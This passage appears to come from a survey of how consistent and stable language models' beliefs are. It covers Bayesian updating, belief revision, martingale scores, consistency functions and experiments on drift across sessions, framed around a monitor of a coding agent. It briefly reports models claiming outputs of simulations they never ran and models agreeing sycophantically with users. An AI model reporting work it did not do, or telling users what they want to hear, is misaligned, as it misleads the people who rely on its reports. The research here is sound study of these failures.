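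Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. In the library example, the bettor stakes one unit on each of two contracts and is guaranteed a total profit of 0.1, so the measure is 0.05. They asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, asking each of 14 questions in a separate session. The average profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

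Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Context affected its answers more. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made them significantly less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with forecasting questions about politics, technology and other subjects. They tested three models against three rules of probability. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

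The agent's Monday and Thursday sessions are also separate, so its answers may disagree for reasons unrelated to the days between them. A monitor can estimate how much disagreement arises this way by asking related questions in separate sessions on the same day. Incoherent answers may still be sincere because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

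### Changing a credence in response to evidence

The standard rule for changing a credence over time is Bayes's rule. If H is a hypothesis and E is new evidence, the new credence in H should be

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in H before the evidence arrived. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable it was overall. The result is the *posterior*.

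Suppose that on Monday the agent has credence 0.9 that the library is safe. On Tuesday a test with several threads crashes. The agent thinks such a crash has a probability of 0.1 if the library is safe, since other bugs could cause it, and 0.6 if the library is unsafe. The overall probability of a crash was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the agent's credence that the library is safe should fall to 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6. If a second test crashes on Wednesday, the same calculation starting from 0.6 gives 0.2. The agent is right to lower its credence, and would be at fault if it still had credence 0.9 on Thursday.

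The second crash counts fully as further evidence only if the two crashes are independent once we know whether the library is safe. If one unrelated bug caused both, the second crash adds almost no evidence.

### Changing beliefs that have no numbers

A note that reads "library is thread-safe" contains no credence to update. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson worked out rules for such plain beliefs in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They represent what someone believes as a set of sentences K that contains everything its members imply. Revising K by a new sentence A gives a set K∗A, which has to satisfy six basic postulates:

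- K∗A contains everything its own members imply.
- K∗A contains A.
- K∗A contains nothing beyond what follows from K together with A.
- If A is compatible with K, then K∗A contains everything that follows from K together with A, so the believer gives nothing up.
- K∗A is consistent, unless A is itself a contradiction.
- Logically equivalent sentences produce the same result.

Two more postulates cover the case where the new sentence is "A and B". If B is compatible with K∗A, revising by "A and B" should give the same result as revising by A and then simply adding B.

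Suppose the agent believes that release 4 of the library is thread-safe and that the project uses release 4. On Thursday it learns that the project's copy is not thread-safe. It must give up at least one of the older beliefs, and the postulates don't determine which. In the 1985 construction, a selection function picks the best of the largest parts of K that are compatible with the new sentence, and the believer keeps what the selected parts have in common. The function has to reflect which beliefs are better supported or more useful, so logic alone doesn't supply it.

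The eight postulates also allow an agent to respond to every contradiction by discarding all its beliefs except the new sentence and what follows from it. An agent that dropped its belief about which programming language the project uses because a thread test failed would break none of the postulates. To count that as a fault, a monitor needs a further standard, such as a requirement to keep beliefs that the evidence doesn't affect.

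The second postulate causes trouble for agents in particular, because it gives every new sentence priority over every old belief. That is reasonable when the source is reliable, but agents also read mistaken forum posts and see tests fail at random. The postulates also suit a world that stays the same while the believer learns about it. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed separate rules for when the world itself has changed. *PreCoMem* similarly separates corrections from updates.

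### Expecting to change one's mind

Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, from his article *Belief and the Will* (1984), connects a believer's present credence with the credences it may have later. In symbols,

Pₜ(A | Pₜ₊ₓ(A) = r) = r

where Pₜ is the believer's credence now and Pₜ₊ₓ its credence at some later time. If the agent supposes on Monday that it will have credence 0.3 in the library's safety on Thursday, then on that supposition its credence on Monday should also be 0.3. Someone who violates the principle is open to a Dutch book with bets on different days. Van Fraassen also compares stating a credence to making a promise, which is hard to take seriously from a person who adds that they probably won't keep it.

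The principle fails when the later self is less reliable than the present one. David Christensen imagined someone who is about to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly. That person shouldn't adopt the confidence in advance. William Talbott's counterexample involves only ordinary forgetting. A person who ate spaghetti tonight is certain of it now, and expecting to have only a modest credence in it a year from now gives them no reason to doubt it today.

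Agents routinely forget. If an agent knows on Monday that a summary may drop the conditions it attached to its answer, it shouldn't defer to what it will believe on Thursday. The principle of deferring to one's later beliefs is most plausible when the agent still has all its earlier evidence, possibly with more, and has reasoned well in between.

Under those conditions, the present credence must equal the average of the possible later ones, each weighted by how likely the believer thinks it is. This is the *martingale property*:

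E[later credence | present credence] = present credence

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 and is about to run a test with two equally likely results. If one result would move it to 0.8 and the other to 0.4, the average is 0.6, which equals its current credence, as the property requires. If the results would instead move it to 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7. The agent can then predict, before running the test, that its credence will rise by 0.1 on average, so its credence should already be 0.7. Either change on its own might still look like a sensible response to evidence.

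Bayes's rule guarantees the property. In the earlier example, a crash has probability 0.15 and lowers the agent's credence from 0.9 to 0.6, while a clean run has probability 0.85 and raises it to about 0.953. The weighted average is still 0.9. The weights are the agent's own probabilities, so a developer who knows that the library is unsafe can reasonably predict that the agent's credence will fall, even though the agent has made no mistake.

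### Beliefs that strengthen themselves

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test of reasoning that doesn't require the right answers. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads another model's reasoning and rates the belief it expresses between 0 and 1. Across many questions, they then fit the line

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

where b_prior is the earlier belief, Δb the change that follows and ε the error. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. For a reasoner with the martingale property it should be zero. A positive slope means *entrenchment*, in which beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. With a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 changes by 0.05 more, in a single reasoning step, than a belief of 0.4.

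The experiments covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events from prediction sites, took positions on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. Some runs included an instruction to think critically, some an instruction to stick to prior beliefs, and some neither.

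When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking for critical thinking barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 without any instruction. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 slopes were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

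Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to have produced the positive slopes. If GPT-4o rates a first belief too high by chance, the belief will seem to fall afterwards, which pushes the slope down. Excessive caution at the start is a better alternative explanation. If a model gives 0.6 to things that nearly always turn out true, good reasoning will tend to raise that number, which produces a positive slope without any bias. In forecasting, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores, which counts against this explanation. For paper review, He and colleagues did not establish the same link, and the contested opinions have no answer key, so initial caution remains a possible explanation in both cases.

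The score also misses uniform drift. If every belief rose by 0.1 regardless of its starting point, the shift would be entirely predictable, but the line would be flat and the score would be zero. The shift would appear in the constant β₀, so a monitor should track both the score and β₀.

### Answering the same question many times

A model can also violate the martingale property when its only new input is its own answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly within one context window, keeping each answer in the context for the next. They call this *prompted predictive resampling*. After each answer, they read the probability of every option directly from the network's output. The model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so the probabilities, averaged over many runs, should stay where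 they began.

With Llama 3.1 8B on a question from a commonsense benchmark, the average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues largely prevented the shift by asking the question several times in the ordinary way, then pasting the resulting *seed answers* into the prompt before the repeated answering began.

They suggest that the model has a coherent belief from the start but needs time to reach it. The accuracy figures are a reason for some doubt. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when they took its belief from long runs without seeds. With five seeds, it was right 78% of the time again. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. The unusual instruction to keep answering may instead have disturbed the model, and the seeds may have returned it towards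 its ordinary answers.

Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early probabilities match the later ones. This substantially reduced the drift and preserved accuracy, but had mixed effects on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian belief, and warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones. The experiments used only two small models, but they are another reason for a monitor to question copies of an agent instead of asking it repeatedly in one session.

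### Following Bayes's rule with the wrong numbers

Newer models can apply Bayes's rule quite well when given the numbers. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, then put the priors and all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without written reasoning, the five models they tested strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to it, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian agent. In a harder version that required simulation, models without access to code sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a Python tool wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

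An agent working on a software project has to supply the probabilities itself. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) study this case in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They treat a model as an *information processing rule*, which takes prior information and the information in new data and returns a new state of knowledge (*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, 2026). They measure how far the model's updates deviate from Bayes's rule, which they call the *information processing gap*. According to Filbry and colleagues, the Bayesian reference comes from the priors and likelihoods the model states.

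Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better task results than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so applying Bayes's rule exactly carries the error into the updated beliefs.

In the library example, suppose a safe library's tests crash 10% of the time, but the agent thinks the figure is 1%. After one crash, Bayes's rule lowers its credence that the library is safe from 0.9 to about 0.13, when the correct likelihood would have given 0.6. An agent that moved only to 0.5 would violate the rule by its own numbers but end up much closer to 0.6. A monitor that enforced consistency here would therefore make the agent's credence less accurate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona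 and colleagues, 2025) also traces most errors to the inputs, in its case poor priors. The models it tested broadly followed Bayes's rule when learning about biased coins.

### Do these norms apply to language models?

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a norm of rationality that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

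Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms don't apply to a model trained only to predict text. Its task is to match its training data, and text from the internet is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is performing its task correctly. Beliefs, by contrast, are defective if they are false. Hofweber and colleagues think a model's internal states can become subject to this standard when developers train the model further to be truthful, for example by rewarding answers that people rate as true. Coherence norms then apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

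In practice, it is hard to tell which standard a contradiction violates. A chatbot has gone through both kinds of training, so the contradiction may be a failure of rationality or an accurate reproduction of its training data. In related work, the same researchers trained a model from scratch on text whose incoherence they could control, and the model's probabilities tracked that incoherence.

Hofweber and colleagues are more sceptical about norms over time. They hold that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models because nobody has a clear account of what it would mean for a model to get evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world and by learning from one another. Developers change a model's beliefs by retraining it or editing its weights, so the model isn't responding to a reason. On their view, the model should still be coherent after such a change, but it hasn't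 broken a rule by changing.

This argument is much less convincing for agents. When a coding agent runs a test and reads the output, that output depends on how the program behaves, as perception depends on what is there. Reading a user's bug report is close to learning from others. Hofweber and colleagues wrote about models by themselves and allow that future systems might be subject to norms on belief over time. A defender of their view could still say that the agent is merely continuing text that happens to include a test result. Answering this objection would require showing that agents change their beliefs because of what the result indicates.

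Some evidence suggests that models can do this. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) argued, from experiments on models trained on synthetic text, that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. The protein experiments extend this to general-purpose models, at least when they reason. Neither result proves that a norm applies to the models, since a system can conform to a rule that doesn't apply to it. Simon Goldstein has argued that models can never be ideally rational because they produce their stated probabilities by sampling words, but people aren't ideally rational either, and the norms still apply to people.

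A developer can set this dispute aside. Users rely on the agent to keep its beliefs in line with the evidence, whether or not it is answerable to reason, and they can demand this of it just as they can demand that a thermometer give the same reading for the same water.

### What the monitor needs besides two beliefs

Suppose a monitor finds that the agent's credence was c₁ = 0.9 on Monday and c₂ = 0.2 on Thursday. Let c* be the credence that Bayes's rule gives, starting from c₁, for the evidence that arrived in between. The change then splits into two parts:

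c₂ − c₁ = (c* − c₁) + (c₂ − c*)

The first part is revision and the second, apart from measurement noise, is drift. With the likelihoods used earlier, two crashes give c* = 0.2, so the whole change is revision. One crash gives c* = 0.6, so the agent has revised by 0.3 and drifted by 0.4. If nothing relevant happened, all 0.7 is drift. The two credences are the same in all three cases, so a monitor that compares only the credences cannot tell a careful agent from an unstable one. It would also miss the agent that stayed at 0.9 after a crash, when its credence should have fallen to 0.6.

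The monitor therefore needs a record of the evidence, including what the agent has lost. If the harness deleted Tuesday's test output before Thursday, the agent may return to 0.9, which is reasonable given what it can still see but wrong given everything it has learned. The monitor also has to judge what counts as evidence. A user who insists that the library is safe might have written it, or might be in a hurry. *BASIL* (2025), which studies models that agree with users too readily, approaches this problem by comparing the credence a model states after such a remark with the one Bayes's rule derives from the model's own prior.

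A belief should sometimes change even though no new evidence has arrived. For example, an agent may reread code it already had and work out that two functions share a buffer. Bayes's rule doesn't cover this case, because an ideal Bayesian would have drawn every logical consequence at once. The monitor has to record the new argument and check whether it is sound, which is one reason to store beliefs together with the grounds for them.

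A session transcript already lists the files an agent opened and the tests it ran, but it rarely records how probable the agent thought each result was. The monitor can query the model for those likelihoods on Thursday, but they may have drifted too. If the agent now says that a safe library would almost never crash, the fall from 0.9 to 0.2 in its belief that the library is safe looks like revision, even if its estimate of that likelihood has changed without explanation. Recording the likelihood before each test runs avoids this problem.

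## How consistent are the answers models give?

Anyone can ask a model two questions and compare the answers, even though most people who rely on it can't inspect its weights or activations. To measure consistency this way, a tester needs a rule for deciding which answers are compatible.

### Scoring a set of answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such a rule a *consistency function* and write it as φ. It takes a set of questions with a model's answers and returns a higher score the better the answers fit one another. For two questions x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, the simplest version is

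φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 0 if the answers are consistent, and −1 if they are not

A model may answer differently each time, so the measure is the expected value of φ over answers sampled from it. The measure is 0 if the model never contradicts itself and −1 if it always does.

Suppose a tester asks the coding agent whether each of six libraries is safe, then asks again in a separate session with different wording. The agent gives matching answers for four libraries, but calls the other two safe once and unsafe once. Its score is (4 × 0 + 2 × (−1)) / 6 = −0.33. The tester can calculate this without knowing which libraries are safe.

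Pres and colleagues illustrate the point with two users who ask about the flavouring MSG. One wants to hear that it is safe, the other that it is harmful, and the model agrees with both. Either answer might seem acceptable on its own, so a reader would notice the fault only by comparing them. This tendency to agree with whatever the user believes is called *sycophancy*.

The general version of the rule combines two relations. R is a relation between the questions, and S is the relation that their answers should then have:

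φ = 1[R → S] − 1

The term 1[R → S] equals 1 if R implies S, and 0 otherwise. For the MSG questions, R is "same question, different user preference" and S is "same meaning".

This formula also gives a score of 0 to any pair of questions for which R does not hold. If the tester added six unrelated pairs to the library example, the score would improve from −0.33 to −0.17, even though the agent would be no more consistent. Scores from two tests are therefore comparable only if both tests leave out unrelated pairs or include the same share of them.

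Choosing S also takes care, because two incompatible statements can both be false. The rule from Pres and colleagues requires opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other. In another of their examples, a model has learned the false claim that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should therefore reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The second claim is also false, so a well-informed model that rejected both would score −1. The rule works when one statement is the exact negation of the other, or when the model has already accepted one of them.

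A simple program can compare yes-or-no answers, but comparing longer answers requires a human judge or another model. A model can also get a perfect consistency score by being evasive. For example, an agent that answered "it depends how you use it" about every library would never contradict itself. A tester should therefore also report how often the model gives a definite answer. Pres and colleagues raise a similar worry about using φ as a training objective.

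### Rewording, negation and entailment

Several older tests are special cases of this function. In a paraphrase test, two questions have the same meaning and should get the same answer. In a negation test, one question negates the other, so the answers should be opposite. An entailment test needs three answers, because a model that accepts A and accepts that A implies B should also accept B.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of logically equivalent questions, 1,750 questions in all. Some versions only change the wording, for example by using the passive voice. Others use double negation or the *contrapositive*, which turns "if a library keeps global state, it is unsafe" into "if a library is safe, it keeps no global state". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but its answers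 were consistent in only 60.3% of the families. Consistency was 94 to 100% for simple rewording, 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for contrapositives.

Part of the gap between 98.9% and 60.3% may come from scoring whole families rather than pairs. If one differing answer makes a family inconsistent, a model that handles each of four rewrites correctly 90% of the time, independently, will be consistent on only 0.9⁴ = 66% of families. Pairwise scores and family scores are therefore not comparable.

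More reasoning helped some models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini rose to 85.4% when it reasoned for longer. The larger GPT-5.4 did not improve overall, because it did better on nested negations but worse on questions with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

A model can fail on a contrapositive without holding conflicting beliefs, because it may not see that the two questions are equivalent. People often miss this too. Simple rewordings are a better test of belief because they require little inference, and GPT-5.4-mini did best on them.

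Small differences in wording can greatly affect models' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix, as in "unsafe", or the separate word "not", as in "not safe". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one.

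Some models also tend to answer "true" to whatever they are asked. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) corrects for this by asking about a statement E and its negation separately, then calculating

w = (p(True | E) − p(True | not E)) / (p(True | E) + p(True | not E))

where p(True | E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, w is 0.8, which indicates a strong belief in E. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, w is only 0.14. A tester who asked only about E would have seen the 0.8 and concluded that the model was fairly confident.

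*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests whether a model that accepts both A and "A implies B" also accepts B. It excludes cases where the model rejects either premise, because the model then has no reason to accept B and its answer about B isn't evidence of coherence or incoherence. Larger Claude models tended to be more coherent, but Claude 1.2 was an exception, and was the most accurate and coherent of all the models tested. The paper warns that consistency in answering questions may not carry over to other settings.

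### Self-consistency as majority voting

The term "self-consistency" often refers to something else, a method for getting better answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) samples up to 40 separate pieces of reasoning about one question and takes the most common final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as

â = arg max over a of Σₖ 1(âᵏ = a)

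where âᵏ is the final answer of the k-th sample. The idea is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. It improved arithmetic in all four models tested.

A majority vote can hide the inconsistency that φ measures. Suppose a model calls the library safe in 22 of 40 samples and unsafe in the other 18. The majority answer is "safe", but 22 × 18 = 396 of the 780 possible pairs of answers contradict each other, so the average score is −0.51. If Thursday's samples split 18 to 22, the majority answer would change to "unsafe", although a shift that small could easily be due to chance.

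Unanimous samples aren't conclusive either, because they all answer the same question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, object that existing evaluations rely too much on confidence in the answer to a single question, so they examine consistency across related questions. For the library, a tester might also ask whether two threads can share a connection, or whether a web server could use the library without locks.

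### Questions with several right answers

A model that always answers correctly is also consistent, so most of these tests partly measure knowledge. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. For example, the model might have to name a prime number from a list that contains only primes. The model can still be inconsistent by changing its answer, so the paper compares its belief before and after more text enters the context.

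Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make a model more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models that received it also made more logical errors. They conclude that consistency of belief and surface consistency need not occur together. If they are right, counting contradictions in an agent's output is a poor way to measure how stable its beliefs are.

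### Before and after a long session

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measures change more directly. A model answers a question, completes a long task, and then answers the question again with the task still in its context.

The researchers used four kinds of task. In a debate, two models from different families argue opposite sides. In persuasion, one model tries to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the other two tasks, which involve no deliberate persuasion, the model either reads a long political text, of up to 80,000 words, or researches such a text on the web.

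For debate and persuasion, the questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, each run three times. One dilemma is whether a city should let street artists hold a loud performance while some of their permits are pending. For reading and research, the questions were 51 political ones, on subjects such as gun control and rent control.

The main figures are percentages of changed answers:

| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: actions | Reading: statements | Reading: actions |
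|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

For statements, the model chooses between a supporting and an opposing sentence, and the percentage is the share of cases in which its choice flips. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed sides in 54.7% of cases. The researchers measured the size of the change separately, on a scale from 0 to 100, counting movement away from the model's original side as positive. A move from 80 to 50 counts as 30, and a move from 80 to 90 as −10. GPT-5 moved 29.2 points on average.

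The debate figures probably overstate how easily models change their answers in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which the paired models disagreed. Random variation also makes some answers flip. It can't have changed many of GPT-5's answers to the political questions, since only 1.7% of them changed after web research. But it may matter more for moral dilemmas, where a model could be almost equally likely to give either answer from the start.

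The percentages also don't separate revision from drift, since a debate may well contain good arguments. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, a study of how models manage beliefs in which some new information should change a model's belief and some should not. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that doesn't require judging each argument: on average, a model shouldn't back down more often on high-confidence answers than on low-confidence ones. A model that backs down on 30% of its high-confidence answers but only 10% of its low-confidence ones fails this standard, however often it backs down overall.

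Making models more resistant to persuasion is also difficult. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested stated beliefs in persuasive conversations and found that current methods for making models more robust have limits that vary widely between models.

### What reading changes

Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political answers after reading a text, or about 14 of the 51. These changes tended to be towards the text's side, but the percentages count changes in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4% of its answers, while the net movement towards the text's side was only about 4.5 percentage points. Many of its changes must therefore have cancelled out, which suggests that its answers were unstable as well as swayed by the text.

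The researchers ran a smaller test on ten topics to check whether the models were responding to relevant information. They replaced the sentences closest in meaning to each topic with a placeholder. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, both with the full texts and with the 200 closest sentences hidden. The researchers infer that the overall framing of a text matters more than the information it contains about the topic.

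That inference is only partly convincing. When Grok 4 read only the 200 closest sentences, it also changed 90% of its answers, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text alone seems to have been enough to change them. The method also selects sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could miss an argument about the size of the state that bears on gun control but doesn't mention guns.

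### From statements to actions

An agent's beliefs matter mainly because they affect what it does, so the researchers also tested actions. In some cases, they asked the model what it would do in a given role, such as a city official dealing with the street artists. In others, they gave it tools and a task in which its choices implied a political position.

In one tool task, the model works at a border checkpoint, where it can list pending applicants, inspect their documents, and approve or deny each one. In the published example, a French business traveller has no documents and the model denies entry. GPT-5-mini, the judge, classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who favours open borders might also turn away someone without documents, because the rules require it. This kind of test is strongest when it compares the same model before and after reading,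 since the rules stay the same and only the context differs.

Changes in the models' actions matched changes in their stated beliefs only loosely, although the paper's abstract describes the two as in line. In debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its actions but only 24.9% of its stated beliefs, while GPT-5 changed more stated beliefs than actions. Because these percentages are totals, even a model with equal percentages for both might have changed its stated beliefs on one set of questions and its actions on another.

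Under persuasion, stated beliefs shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Monitoring only an agent's statements could therefore miss later changes in its behaviour.

The researchers measured a second time immediately after the task and did not determine how long the changes last. Such a change could reach the coding agent's Thursday session only through a note or summary written after the change occurred.

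### The secret number

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that gives a model no reason to change its mind, whereas debates and books might. The model receives ten numbers between 0 and 99 and must secretly choose one. A second model then tries to identify the number with yes-or-no questions.

After each turn, the researchers ask the model which number it chose. They ask in a copy of the conversation so the question doesn't affect the main game. The *drift rate* is the number of times the model's answer changes, divided by the number of turns. If the answer changes four times in ten turns, the drift rate is 40%.

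The average drift rate was 17% for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 43% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number every time. In a second version, which used objects and other entities instead of numbers, the rates ranged from 11% to 38%. Nearly every game contained at least one change. Sampling noise doesn't explain these changes for the standard models, because the researchers set them to pick the most probable token every time. Reasoning increased drift in the number game for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 but reduced it for Claude.

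The drift rate registers only which number comes out on top. To capture smaller changes, Luo and colleagues also calculate the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the model's probabilities at one turn, Pₜ, and at the turn before, Pₜ₋₁:

D(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) = Σᵢ Pₜ(i) · ln(Pₜ(i) / Pₜ₋₁(i))

Suppose only two numbers are possible, and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. If nothing changes, it is 0. The order matters, so the reverse change gives 0.37. GPT-4o's divergence averaged 0.66 nats per turn in the number game, so its probabilities were changing a good deal.

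### Less drift, as many contradictions

Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on 1,009 game dialogues without contradictions. They used two training signals, separately and together. One penalised KL divergence from the model's first set of probabilities, which pulled later answers towards the first. The other, *cross-entropy*, trained the model to reproduce the answers to the copied question.

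| Training | Drift rate | Games with any change | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| KL only | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 95% |

The figures in the last column make sense only as rates of contradiction. The paper defines this measure as the share of games with no violation, but it marks lower values as better and describes a fall from 81% to 29% for DeepSeek V3.1 as a reduction in violations.

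On this reading, training the model towards its first answer cut drift from about 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Cross-entropy training had almost the opposite effect. Training could evidently change either the number the model named as its secret or what it said in the game without changing the other.

The evidence is thin, however. All the percentages for whole games are multiples of 1/21, which suggests only 21 games for each version. Some games also branched from existing ones and shared their opening turns, so the results are not fully independent.

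### A changed belief, or none?

Luo and colleagues describe the drift as a change in an internal belief, but the model may never have chosen a number. Nothing in the conversation records a choice, and the drift stopped when the researchers put the chosen number in the context. A model could still hold a choice in its stored keys and values, as Claude seems to do with a planned rhyme, but these results give little evidence of this.

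GPT-4o's results fit the second explanation well. It never contradicted itself in the number game, although the number it named changed on 43% of turns. A model could produce this pattern by giving answers that fit the conversation so far and picking a suitable number only when someone asks for it.

DeepSeek V3.1's results on entities also suggest that the model had not settled on an answer. The entity it named changed on 38% of turns, but the average KL divergence was only 0.09. Such small shifts in probability can change the top choice that often only if several candidates are nearly tied, whereas a model that had settled on one entity should have given it most of the probability.

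However, GPT-4o changed its answer less often than a model picking at random from five remaining numbers, which would name a different one 80% of the time. This consistency might come from a remembered choice or from a standing preference for certain numbers.

One way to decide is to test whether the model uses the number it named when answering other questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions for a similar purpose. After a model makes a false claim, the researchers ask a question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim or is only stating it. A judge then labels the reply as consistent with belief, inconsistent, hedging or incoherent. In the number game, one could check whether the model's next answer fits the number it just named in the copy. If the model names 62 and then denies that its number is above 50,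 it wasn't using 62 to answer.

If the named numbers don't guide anything else the models do, they aren't beliefs, and the game shows that models can fail to form a lasting state when told to, which is a different fault from losing one. The game would also provide little evidence about beliefs such as "Paris is in France", which are stored in the weights from training and don't depend on a recent choice.

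### Comparing sessions and versions

All of these experiments stay within a single session, whereas the coding agent gave its two answers in different sessions. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) covers many sessions, with 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. But the model's task is to estimate what a simulated user now believes about subjects such as vaccines or politics.

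Myakala and colleagues tested seven models from an older generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving the models access to earlier sessions raised their scores by an average of 0.09 for following justified changes, but only 0.02 for resisting drift. The researchers conclude that memory alone doesn't prevent drift.

Their drift score can't support that conclusion. It checks whether the model's estimate moved in the same direction as the user's true belief, in sessions where that belief should not have changed. If the true change is exactly zero, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model's estimate is. If it is slightly above zero because of small differences between annotators, the score depends on the direction of that noise. The dialogues were also written in advance, so the models could not influence the user.

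A second measure from the same work would be more useful for an agent's own beliefs. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate changes, minus the share of sessions without new evidence in which it changes. An agent whose stated beliefs changed in 60% of sessions with relevant test results and in 15% of sessions without them would score 0.45. An agent whose beliefs never changed would score 0, as would one whose beliefs changed equally often with and without evidence.

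The consistency function can also compare sessions. R would be "the same question, with no relevant evidence or argument in between", and S would be "the same answer". The baseline would be the rate of disagreement between sessions on the same day. Suppose 12% of 200 pairs of answers given on the same day disagree, and 20% of another 200 pairs given four days apart disagree. The difference of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it is probably real. With 50 pairs in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

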